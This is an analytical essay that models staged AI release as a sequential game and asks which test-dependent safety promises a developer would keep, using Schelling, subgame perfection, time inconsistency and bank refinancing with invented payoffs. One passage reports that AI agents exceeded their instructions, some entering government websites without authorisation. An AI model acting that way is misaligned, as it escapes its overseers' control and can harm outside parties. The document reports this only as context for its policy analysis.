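# Staged AI release as a sequential game: which test-dependent promises a developer can credibly keep

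## Staged release, safety tests and the idea of a credible promise

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system available in steps instead of all at once. A company may release a newly trained model first to its own staff, then to a few vetted customers, and finally to the general public. Developers often test the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and promise not to move to the next stage unless the results are good enough or suitable protections are in place. A gate is the point between two stages where such a promise applies.

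A promise of this kind is easy to make but harder to keep if a test fails when the model is finished, the money is spent and customers are waiting. A self-interested developer might then go ahead with the release anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do, has had a precise way since the 1960s to distinguish the threats and promises that a party would carry out from those that it would not.

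### How staged release began and what it means now

The practice got its name in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and GPT-2, trained on eight million web pages, could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI declined to publish these weights because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead.

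At first OpenAI withheld the rest. MIT Technology Review reported that the company changed course in May and began to speak of a "staged release" of ever larger versions. A model with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the first. OpenAI meant the pauses to give people time to study each version, discuss its effects on society and see what happened after each step.

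In August OpenAI came close to describing a gate. It planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but said that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the version just released, could change the plan. It did not say which findings would be enough to change it. The evidence by November was mixed. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest model's, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

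OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. Other organisations had released larger models since August, and the company said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. But GPT-2 is a weak test of whether a developer will hold back a model, because nobody had defined in advance what would count as a failure. Larger models were also already available, so refusing to publish would have prevented less harm than it might have in February.

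A model can also reach a later stage of release without the developer deciding to move it there. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

GPT-2's stages were model sizes. Today most leading models stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers use them through an application programming interface (API) without holding the weights. The forum post *Staged release* says that the term has no precise definition in this setting, but roughly means releasing a model narrowly at first and using that release to find and fix problems. A developer might first offer a weaker version, admit only a few users, or switch off some functions, such as further training on a user's own data. The post gives the idea only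 mild support. It argues that stages add little if a new model is barely more capable than its predecessors, or if the developer is already good at testing and at catching misuse, and that they matter more where those defences are poor. Some people use the term more broadly. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), for example, applied it to increasing levels of openness, from research papers to an API and finally to the weights.

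The move from releasing weights to offering API access lets a developer withdraw a model after release, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls forced the AI company Anthropic to take two of its top models offline in June 2026. Withdrawing a model does not undo any harm it has already caused.

For a leading model today, four stages are enough to describe the usual path: training, internal use, restricted access and full release.

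Internal use begins once the model is doing real work inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the model is not yet operational, and from any release to outsiders. Staff often use versions with fewer protections than the public would get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they may let a model write code on company systems or start training runs. Users, journalists and researchers notice faults in a product on the market, but outsiders see almost nothing of internal use unless the company discloses it.

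A model that speeds up its developer's own research also has value before the first sale, so it is still worth something to the developer if it is never released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and suggests that competition may lead those companies to offer less to outsiders.

Restricted access is release to a limited set of vetted users. In June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access to its GPT-5.6 models at the request of the US government, and planned to make the models generally available in the following weeks. According to The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during this preview. The developer therefore does not always decide alone who gets access. Anthropic had taken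 a similar approach with its model Mythos in April. Full release, the last stage, makes the system available to the general public.

### Promises of the form "if this, then that"

Developers make most of the promises attached to these stages in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on dangerous abilities, tests and protections. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys the field with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

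A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, under the developer's policy, calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting the weights from theft. An if-then commitment is a promise to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. In Bengio and colleagues' example, if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it will add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

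Under that promise, the developer can still release the model once the safeguards work, though this takes extra engineering and perhaps a delay. For the highest levels of danger, some frameworks contain a much more demanding "then", under which the developer does not release the model at all or stops developing it.

The public record mostly concerns promises that a developer can keep while still releasing its model. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the heightened safeguards as a precaution. This is evidence that if-then commitments can change what companies do. But the companies released those models, so the episodes are little evidence of what a developer would do if keeping its promise left it with nothing to sell. Bengio and colleagues also report that outside checks on compliance are still limited, that no standard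 audit exists, and that companies kept an earlier set of voluntary commitments unevenly.

A developer makes an if-then commitment before it knows the test result and acts afterwards, when its interests may be different. Economists long ago encountered the same problem in a simpler setting.

### A price war that nobody would fight

In game theory, a game consists of players, their possible moves, the order of those moves, what each player knows when moving, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) uses a small example about entry into a market.

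One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself and earns 300. A second firm, the entrant, decides whether to come in, at a cost of 10. If it does, the incumbent has two options. It can share the market (Rasmusen's word is "collude"), in which case competition cuts total revenue to 100 and each firm takes half. Or it can fight by slashing its price until nobody earns anything. A game tree sets this out in the order of play:

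```
Entrant
 ├─ Stay out ................ entrant 0,    incumbent 300
 └─ Enter → Incumbent
             ├─ Share ....... entrant 40,   incumbent 50
             └─ Fight ....... entrant -10,  incumbent 0
```

Each node is a point where a player chooses, and each sequence of choices ends in a pair of payoffs. The entrant's payoff of 40 is its half of the revenue minus the cost of entry.

Before the entrant decides, the incumbent announces that it will fight anyone who enters. If the entrant believes this, it stays out, because entering would bring a loss of 10 and staying out a payoff of 0. The incumbent then keeps its 300 without cutting prices.

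To see what is wrong with this happy result, one needs the notion of a strategy. A strategy is a complete plan. It names an action for every node at which the player might have to move, including nodes that the actual play never reaches. The incumbent therefore has a strategy even when no one enters: either "share if entry occurs" or "fight if entry occurs". Combining the two firms' strategies gives four cases, with the entrant's payoff first:

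| | Incumbent would share | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. This game has two. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. The entrant's payoff would drop from 40 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would drop from 50 to 0 if it fought. In the second, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight if it enters. Neither can gain by changing its strategy, because the entrant would lose 10 by entering and the incumbent earns 300 whatever it plans as long as the entrant stays out.

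So the threat passes the Nash test, but only because no one ever calls on the incumbent to carry it out. Suppose the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent now faces a choice between 50 and 0, its announcement is in the past, and it shares. An entrant that can work this out will ignore the announcement and enter. (The game happens once; an incumbent that expects a whole series of entrants has a reputation to think about.)

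The part of the tree that starts with the incumbent's decision is a subgame. Rasmusen defines a subgame as a node, everything that follows it and the final payoffs, provided every player knows when play has reached that node. The whole game is also a subgame. A plan is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play ever reaches it. "Stay out, and fight if entry occurs" is an equilibrium of the whole game but not of the subgame after entry, because fighting is not the incumbent's best move there.

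The usual way to find a subgame-perfect plan is backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last decision, replacing that decision with its result, and repeating this for each earlier decision back to the start of the tree. Here the incumbent moves last and prefers 50 to 0, so it shares the market. The entrant therefore enters, since that gives it 40 rather than 0. Only the equilibrium in which the firms share the market survives. The incumbent gets 50 instead of the 300 it would have kept if the entrant had believed its threat, and it cannot change this by talking.

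A player's decision at each node depends on its continuation payoff, which is what it expects to gain from that point onward, excluding anything already spent or earned. The entrant considers its 10 when deciding whether to enter, but not afterwards, because by then the money is spent whatever it does next.

Rasmusen gives a reason to rule out a plan to fight entry even when no entry is expected: the entrant might enter by mistake. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, an incumbent that plans to share does better on average by 5 (a tenth of the 50 at stake) than one that plans to fight. Planning to fight does no worse than planning to share only if entry is impossible.

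Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced this refinement of Nash equilibrium in a 1965 paper on competition among a few firms. He wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of the game that play does not reach. In 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he proposed a stricter test, reserved the word "perfect" for it and renamed the older idea "subgame perfect".

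### What makes a threat or a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling had already described the problem without this apparatus. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he pointed out that some so-called threats only convey information. A firm that threatens to match a competitor's price cut, when it would do so anyway, is reporting its own incentives. The difficult case is a threat to do something that the speaker would have no reason to do when the time came. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defined a true threat as one in which the speaker says that he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". He suggested calling the first kind a "warning".

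Safety promises divide in the same way. A developer might hold back a model that failed its tests anyway, for example because it expects lawsuits and lost customers to cost more than sales would bring in. Its promise then informs outsiders about its interests, and they can rely on it as long as those interests last. If the developer would prefer to release the model, outsiders can rely on the promise only if something else would stop it from releasing.

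Schelling's remedy is commitment. A player can change its own later incentives so that carrying out the threat becomes the best choice, and an arrangement of this sort is a commitment device. It may remove the other option altogether, hand the decision to someone with different interests, or attach a penalty to backing down. The size of the penalty matters, as a small addition to the entry game shows. Let the incumbent deposit a bond with a third party and forfeit it if it shares the market after entry. (The bond and its amounts are invented for this illustration.)

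With a bond of 60, sharing brings the incumbent 50 − 60 = −10 and fighting brings 0, so it would fight. The entrant foresees this and stays out, and the incumbent keeps both its 300 and its bond. With a bond of 40, sharing still brings 10, so the incumbent would share and the entrant comes in. The incumbent ends up with 10, when it would have had 50 without a bond. Schelling draws the same conclusion about penalties in general, that one too small to change the later choice is just a self-inflicted loss.

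Promises need the same kind of support. Schelling wrote that enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. The second condition is hard to meet in AI. If a developer promises to act on "concerning" test results without defining them, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its promise, and they may never learn of a failed test during internal use. Private results also complicate the theory. If only the developer knows that a test has failed, the other players cannot tell which node the game has reached, so no separate subgame begins there and subgame perfection is much less useful for judging which promises are credible. It is easiest to start with results that everyone can see.

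The analogy with the price war breaks down in one respect. A successful threat never has to be carried out, because the entrant stays out of the market. A failed safety test can't be deterred in this way. The result depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and game theorists would treat it as a move by "Nature", a player without aims who acts by chance. A developer can improve its odds by starting on safeguards early, but it still has to expect that some test will fail and that it will then bear the full loss from keeping its promise, however firmly it has bound itself.

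Schelling notes that a one-sided promise can still be worth making if it leads someone else to a choice that benefits both. A developer whose word people trust may find it easier to win cautious customers, recruit worried researchers or persuade a government that strict rules are unnecessary. It can gain all of these benefits before any test fails, even if it never intended to keep the promise. Sincerity does not make a promise credible either, because the incumbent in the entry game may also have meant what it said.

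A promise is credible if keeping it will be the developer's best choice when the time comes. Backward induction therefore starts at a gate where the test has failed and compares the developer's continuation payoffs from holding back and from releasing anyway, including any penalty for breaking the promise.

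## The release game solved from its last stage

That comparison needs a complete game, with players, an order of moves and payoffs. The game below is small enough to check by hand. Its numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real company.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The game has three players. The developer chooses whether to train a model and, later, what to do with it. An outside audience of customers, staff and government decides whether to believe the developer's promise. Chance sets the result of the safety test.

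The developer first promises not to release the model in full if it fails the test. If the audience believes this, the developer immediately gains 25, for instance because cautious customers sign up early. It then decides whether to spend 40 on training. A trained model passes the test with probability 0.6, and everyone sees the result. If the model passes, it goes on sale and earns 100. If it fails, the developer must decide whether to keep its promise.

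```
Promise → Audience believes (+25) or does not (0) → Developer
 ├─ Do not train ........................... 0
 └─ Train (-40) → Chance
     ├─ Pass (0.6) → Release ............... 100
     └─ Fail (0.4) → Developer
         ├─ Release now .................... 70
         ├─ Repair, then release ........... 75  (if a repair exists)
         └─ Restricted access for good ..... 30
```

The figures after the test are continuation payoffs, so they leave out the 40 already spent on training and the 25 that the developer may already have received. The audience gains if it believes a promise that the developer then keeps, loses if it believes one that the developer then breaks, and neither gains nor loses if it ignores the promise. So it believes the promise only if it expects the developer to keep it.

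The test in this game is an analysis of the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities passes if its safeguards work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks commonly require this analysis as well as an evaluation of the model's abilities before safeguards are added.

The developer's promise is in doubt because the developer has a second choice, which some formal models of AI release leave out. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory that can give the defenders of computer systems access to a new model before attackers get it. The paper uses backward induction to solve the contest between attackers and defenders, but the laboratory fixes the length of the head start at the outset and cannot shorten it later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four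 ways of releasing a model, from controlled access to publishing its weights, and also assumes that the laboratory can commit to the policy and timing it announces. This assumption is reasonable for working out which policy would be best, but a model that makes it cannot show whether a developer would stick to that policy.

The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) is a closer match. In the first period, the developer can sell its system to a limited number of users to learn what harm it does. In the second, it either sells the system to everyone or withdraws it. The moves come in the same order as here, but the developer has made no promises.

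### The condition for keeping a promise

Backward induction starts after a failed test, where only the developer's last move remains. Four quantities matter at that point. *R* is the revenue from releasing the model now. *L* is the part of the expected harm that falls on the developer, through lawsuits or lost customers for example. *F* is any further cost of breaking the promise, such as a penalty. *K* is the continuation payoff from the best action that the promise still allows. The developer keeps its promise if

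*K* > *R* − *L* − *F*

In the basic example there is no penalty, so *F* is 0. With *R* at 100 and *L* at 30, releasing now is worth 70, so the developer keeps any promise that leaves it an option worth more than 70. The cost of training has already been spent, so it does not affect this choice.

If the developer does equally well by keeping or breaking its promise, backward induction doesn't determine which it will do. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, changes the payoffs of an entry game so that the incumbent does equally well by fighting or giving way, and either plan can then be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Outsiders therefore have little reason to rely on such a promise.

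### Promising to delay and promising to withhold

Suppose the developer has promised to release a failed model only after repairing it. The repair removes the harm and costs 25 in engineering and lost sales, leaving the developer with 75. Because this is more than 70, the developer keeps the promise. It would have made the repair anyway, so by promising it only informs the audience of its interests, as with a warning in Schelling's sense.

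If the repair takes longer and costs 45, repairing the model before release is worth 55 to the developer, while releasing the faulty model at once is worth 70. The developer therefore releases the faulty model, and the promise fails even though a repair exists. Revenue is 100 either way, so the choice depends on whether the delay costs the developer more than the loss of 30 it would avoid. The quick repair costs only 25, so in that case the developer would repair the model first.

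A promise never to release the model if no repair is possible is much harder to keep than a promise to delay, because the developer gives up most of its revenue instead of postponing it. The best action the promise allows is permanently restricted access, which is worth 30, while releasing now is worth 70, so the developer breaks the promise. Without a penalty, the developer would keep it only if the expected harm to the developer were above 70, more than twice the figure in the example.

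In practice one sentence may contain both promises. "We will not release this model until it is safe" is a promise to delay if a repair works and a promise to withhold if none does, and the developer may not know which when the test fails. Say that the quick repair costs 25 whether or not it works, and that it works with chance *r*. If it works, the developer gets 75. If it does not, the developer is back at the last gate without a repair and releases the model for 70, which leaves 45 after the cost of the attempt. Trying the repair is therefore worth

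75*r* + 45(1 − *r*) = 45 + 30*r*

and this is more than 70 only if *r* is above five in six. A developer that gives the repair an 80% chance releases the model straight away. One that gives it a 90% chance makes an honest attempt, and if that fails it releases the model anyway. If its estimate is right, nine out of ten such episodes end with the developer keeping its word, and an observer who saw only those would think that the promise to withhold was sound as well.

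In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was delaying the model, while CBS News (2026), in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version gave up on tasks less easily, and the company had to weigh this strength against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A developer would hold the model back if it expected a quick repair and would have waited in any case, but also if it meant to give up the revenue for good. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement alone which kind of developer OpenAI was.

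### What it is worth to be bound

The next step back is the start of the game. From here on, a failed model cannot be repaired, so the developer's promise is to withhold it. A developer is bound if a commitment device prevents it from releasing a failed model, and unbound if it has only promised not to.

The audience believes the promise only if the developer is bound, because it can work out that an unbound developer would choose 70 over 30 at the last gate. An unbound developer therefore does not get the 25.

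| | Belief | Training | Test passed (chance 0.6) | Test failed (chance 0.4) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bound, audience believes** | 25 | −40 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| **Unbound, audience does not believe** | 0 | −40 | 60 | 28 | 48 |
| **Unbound, audience believes by mistake** | 25 | −40 | 60 | 28 | 73 |

The bound developer expects a payoff of 57 and the unbound one 48, so the unbound developer would give up as much as 9 to be bound. Schelling makes the same point about a company's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, even though the right looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives.

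The developer prefers the last row, where the audience believes a promise that the developer does not intend to keep. An audience could make this mistake only if it had to guess the payoffs. It could then take a long time to find out, because the model passes in six games out of ten and the promise is not tested in those games.

Binding pays when the value *B* of the audience's belief is larger than the expected cost of keeping the promise. If *p* is the chance of failure and there is no penalty, the condition is

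*B* > *p*(*R* − *L* − *K*)

Here 25 is larger than 0.4 × 40 = 16, and the two sides are equal when the chance of failure is 0.625. A developer that privately expects to fail with chance 0.7 would lose 3 by binding itself, so commitment appeals most to developers that expect to pass the test. If a developer accepts a costly commitment device, outsiders can infer that it is probably confident about the test, but not whether that confidence is justified. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are generally more optimistic about harm than the rest of society.

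### How a weak last gate undoes the earlier ones

Suppose that just before training starts, a smaller trial version of the model behaves dangerously, and the chance that the full model will fail its test rises from 0.4 to 0.9. By then the developer has either received the 25 or missed it, so that amount no longer affects its decision.

If the bound developer trains the model, it expects −40 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = −3 from this point on. Stopping is worth 0, so it stops. The unbound developer expects −40 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70 = 33 from training, so it trains the model.

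The game can also include an earlier gate, a promise not to start training if the early signs are bad. The bound developer keeps this promise without any further commitment device, because it would lose money by going ahead. The unbound developer breaks it, because keeping it would mean giving up 33. Both face the same training cost and the same bad news, and they differ only in what they will do after a failed test. Failure reduces the bound developer's payoff from 100 to 30 but the unbound developer's only to 70, so a warning of failure gives only the bound developer a good enough reason to stop.

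If the model's chance of failure is *p*, the same calculation gives an expected payoff from training of 60 − 70*p* for the bound developer and 60 − 30*p* for the unbound one. The bound developer's payoff turns negative when *p* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. The unbound developer's payoff is never negative, since it is still 30 when the model is certain to fail.

Adding more gates in between would not change this. A developer that will end with full release whatever the tests find counts the revenue from that release at every stage, so stopping at any stage means giving it up. A firm gate before full release only partly replaces the earlier ones. At a 0.8 chance of failure, the developer bound by it still expects a payoff of 4 from training and goes ahead. The gate also does nothing about harm that the model causes while staff are using it inside the company.

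Bad news also gives the developer a reason to escape its commitment. Its expected payoff is now 0 if it stays bound and 33 if it is free, so it would pay up to 33 to get out. Schelling warned that whoever holds such a bond might accept a modest sum to let the bound party out.

The last gate affects whether a developer has any use for tests. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, some trial results would lead the developer to withdraw its system, so a first trial with more users raises its expected payoff in the second period, up to the size at which the trial is certain to be informative. In the release game without a repair, no result would change what the unbound developer does, so it gains nothing from the test and has no reason of its own to run it carefully. Early warnings are also useless to it, but they have some value for the bound developer. If a warning comes one time in three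 and the chance of failure without one is 0.15, the overall chance of failure is still 0.4, but the bound developer can now skip training after a warning, which raises its expected total from 57 to 58.

In September 2026, OpenAI promised a delay at an earlier gate. Beaumont reports that it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". If new safeguards are cheap and quick to build, OpenAI may gain from keeping this promise. If they prove slow or impossible to build, the promise's credibility depends on what OpenAI would later do with a finished model that was still unsafe, because that determines how much the company gives up by not training one.

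When the release game is played once, a developer's good behaviour at the earlier gates is no evidence of how it will behave at the last one, because the audience knows the developer can gain by cheating there. This seems to conflict with Schelling's advice to split a large promise into a series of small ones, so that each party can test the other's good faith at little risk and the trust they build becomes worth more than the gain from cheating. A staged release looks like such a series, but trust is valuable because of later dealings, and a game played once has none after the last gate.

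People don't always use backward induction. In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass the pot to the other. Backward induction implies that the first player should claim it immediately. In experiments relatively few do, and the players earn more as a result. This is a good reason to distrust backward induction over a long chain of moves, but the release game is short, and its last step only requires a company to compare 70 with 30.

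The audience has the harder task because it has to predict that step from outside. Osborne describes two ways players might come to expect subgame-perfect behaviour. They may have played often enough to see what follows every move, including mistakes. Or they may know each other's preferences, know that the others are rational, and deduce the rest. Hardly anyone has seen what a developer does when its model fails the last gate and no repair is available, so for now the audience has to deduce it, which requires knowing the developer's payoffs.

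### The developer's loss and society's loss

The 30 of expected harm in the example is only the part that falls on the developer. Commey writes a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus a share of the total harm. If that share is a tenth, an expected loss of 30 to the developer means a total expected harm of 300.

To compare the developer's choice with society's, assume, as Guerreiro and colleagues do, that the price captures everything users gain from the system, so the revenue of 100 also measures their benefit. Assume too that restricted access does no harm. Releasing the failed model is then worth 100 − 300 = −200 to society, against 30 for restricted access, while the developer compares 70 with 30. Society would prefer release only if total expected harm were below 70, but the developer would release the model as long as the harm was below 700. Between those thresholds, the developer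 releases a model that society would want restricted. Guerreiro and colleagues find a similar middle range in their own model, where the developer suffers only as much from the harm as a single household does.

A small private gain can therefore come with a large public loss. By skipping the slow repair, the developer gets 70 instead of 55, a gain of 15. Society gets −200 instead of 55, a loss of 255.

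Optimism about harm widens the gap. If the developer believes that total harm will be 200, it puts its own share at 20 and values immediate release at 80, so it skips even the quick repair, which is worth 75. Making the developer bear the full harm would not necessarily close the gap. Landolt and colleagues warn that the laboratory in their game, which counts defenders' losses in full, may still give defenders a shorter head start than is best for society because it weighs those losses against its private cost of waiting.

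A promise to hold a model back can be credible without being good to keep. Commey points out that restriction delays only those who have no other route to a similar model. In its baseline, the paper assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years, in which case restriction gives those attackers an advantage. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since it also helps unskilled attackers and nobody can recall published weights. A developer's profit also excludes some benefits of wide access, such as privacy and competition, so the developer could hold back a model even when releasing it would be better for society.

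### The inputs that are hardest to estimate

Revenue is probably the easiest number to estimate, because earlier models have prices and sales. The cost of delay is much harder to estimate. Landolt and colleagues write that it "cannot be grounded in public data", so they tried a range of values. The best head start for defenders shortened in steps as the assumed cost rose, so any particular length depends on the cost they chose. In the release game, raising the cost of repair from 25 to 45 makes the developer break a promise it would otherwise keep.

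The harm that would fall on the developer is even harder to estimate, because the worst outcomes have no track record and courts have not settled who would pay for them. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger harm does not count for more in its decision. Schelling gives the example of a contractor whose promise a court cannot enforce because the contractor has no assets to pay damages.

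The outcome of the game depends on the harm the developer expects, which outsiders cannot observe. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax based on developers' own forecasts would fail for this reason, since each developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to pay less. A developer in the release game has a similar incentive to exaggerate its pessimism. If it claims to fear ruinous losses from a bad release, its promise to withhold looks like self-interest, and the audience may believe it without asking for a commitment device.

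The promise to delay for a quick repair is more sensitive to errors in these numbers than the promise to withhold. It holds by only 5, so if the developer's expected harm were 24 instead of 30, immediate release would be worth 76 and the promise would fail. The promise to withhold fails by 40. An outsider with only rough estimates can therefore be fairly sure that a developer will break an unsupported promise to withhold a model that would sell well, but much less sure that it will keep a promise to delay.

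A higher value for restricted access could overturn that result. The example sets this value at 30, but internal use and a few large customers may make it far higher. If it were 75, the developer would keep its promise to withhold the model even with no penalty for breaking it. But the developer would still use the failed model itself or supply it to selected customers, and a promise about full release does not cover any resulting harm.

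## Why finishing one stage weakens the threat to stop at the next

Once the developer in the release game has spent 40 on training, that cost is sunk. It is the same on every remaining branch, so it no longer affects the developer's choice. The developer could have saved the money only by stopping before training, and that option is gone.

Suppose the invented cost of training rises to 80, with no repair available and the rest of the game unchanged. With a 60% chance of passing, training is worth 60 + 28 − 80 = 8 to an unbound developer, so it trains the model. If the model fails, the developer releases it, because release brings 70 and it would otherwise get 30. Had the developer known that the model would fail, it would not have trained it, because 70 is less than the training cost of 80.

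If the payoff from releasing a failed model is less than the cost of training but more than the payoff from withholding, a developer would not train a model it knew would fail, but would release one it had already trained. Two developers with the same sales prospects and expected harm face the same choice after the test, even if one spent a hundred times as much on training.

### Plans that are best only when made

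A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that governments face this problem even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its policies will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose living there is worth an extra 50 to the residents, a flood would cost them 200, and dams to prevent it would cost the government 80 (the numbers are invented). Houses with dams give society 50 − 80 = −30, and houses without dams give −150. An empty plain gives 0, so the government should announce that it won't build dams. If people believe this, they stay away. But once the houses are standing, the government prefers −30 to −150 and builds the dams. People who foresee this move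 in and gain 50.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. With a fixed number of periods, backward induction finds such a policy. To show what it misses, they take two periods in which the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ and citizens make decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Social welfare *S* depends on all four. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives treats *x*₁ as settled and sets

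∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) = 0

The best plan from the start has to satisfy a longer condition, because citizens choose *x*₁ with the later policy in mind:

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0

The added term is the effect of the expected later policy on early decisions, multiplied by the value of those decisions to society. It is zero if citizens don't look ahead or if their early decisions don't matter to society.

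In the release game, this term corresponds to the 25 the developer gains if the audience believes its promise. The developer counts this gain at the start but not at the last gate.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For instance, they suggest that new rules on taxes and money could take effect two years after the legislature passes them. A safety framework lacks this protection if its developer can rewrite it a week before a release. A notice period longer than the model's commercial life would provide it, as long as someone other than the developer decides what counts as an emergency.

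### The second loan

Banks face a similar problem when a borrower with a disappointing project asks for more money. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models this problem with projects that each need one unit of capital per period. A good project takes one period, while a poor one takes two and earns nothing until it is finished. At first, the bank can't tell which kind it is financing.

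When a poor project comes back unfinished, the bank can stop and lose the first loan, for a payoff of −1. Or it can lend again and get Π − 2, where Π is what it expects to collect from the completed project after the cost of monitoring it. It lends again if

Π − 2 > −1, which means Π > 1

The whole project loses money if Π is below 2. When Π is 1.5, for example, the bank loses 1 by stopping and only 0.5 by lending again, so it makes the second loan on a project it should never have financed.

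The damage goes beyond that one loan because entrepreneurs know from the start whether their project is good or poor. In the case Dewatripont and Maskin focus on, the owner of a poor project gains if it is completed and loses if the bank stops it halfway, so she applies only if she expects a second loan. If the bank could bind itself to refuse that loan, she would not apply. If half of all entrepreneurs have good projects that each earn the bank 1, and each poor project it finances loses 0.5, the bank averages 0.5 per entrepreneur when it can bind itself. When it can't, it finances the poor projects too and averages only 0.25. The bank would like to threaten to stop, but "sunk costs may well render this threat incredible".

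Each part of the model has a counterpart at a release gate, shown here with the training cost of 80:

| Lending | Release after a failed test | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| First loan (1) | Cost of training | 80 |
| Second loan (1) | Harm the developer expects to bear | 30 |
| Return on the completed project (Π) | Revenue from full release | 100 |
| Return on a stopped project (0) | Permanently restricted access | 30 |
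| Lend again if Π − 1 > 0 | Release if revenue minus harm exceeds the value of restricted access | 70 > 30 |
| Overall loss if Π − 2 < 0 | Overall loss if revenue minus harm is below the cost of training | 70 − 80 = −10 |

Within a company, the leadership is in the bank's position and the team that proposes a training run is in the entrepreneur's. The team may know better than the leadership how dangerous a design could be. If the team expects the leadership to release whatever it finishes, it has little reason to choose a safer design that will sell less well. Punishing the team later is also difficult. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that threats of legal sanctions against entrepreneurs may not be credible if the project can't be finished without those entrepreneurs. A developer may likewise need the team that built an unsafe model to repair it.

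A contract between the bank and the entrepreneur does not solve the problem, because both gain from a second loan and can agree to change the terms. Dewatripont and Maskin instead divide the capital between two banks. The first bank's monitoring raises the project's return, but the second bank cannot see how carefully the first monitors. The first bank must give up part of the return to get the second loan, so it has less reason to monitor and the project becomes less valuable. If Π falls below 1, refinancing is no longer profitable and owners of poor projects stop applying.

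A developer could imitate this with a gate that it can pass only if someone who gains less from release consents. Dividing the funding would be less effective. A bank can end a project by withholding the new capital needed for the second period, but a finished model needs little new money before release. Repairing a faulty model may need a lot, so an investor who refuses further funding could block the repair while leaving the developer free to release the model anyway. Dewatripont and Maskin find a related drawback in their setting, where the arrangement that stops poor projects can also discourage very profitable ones that take two periods.

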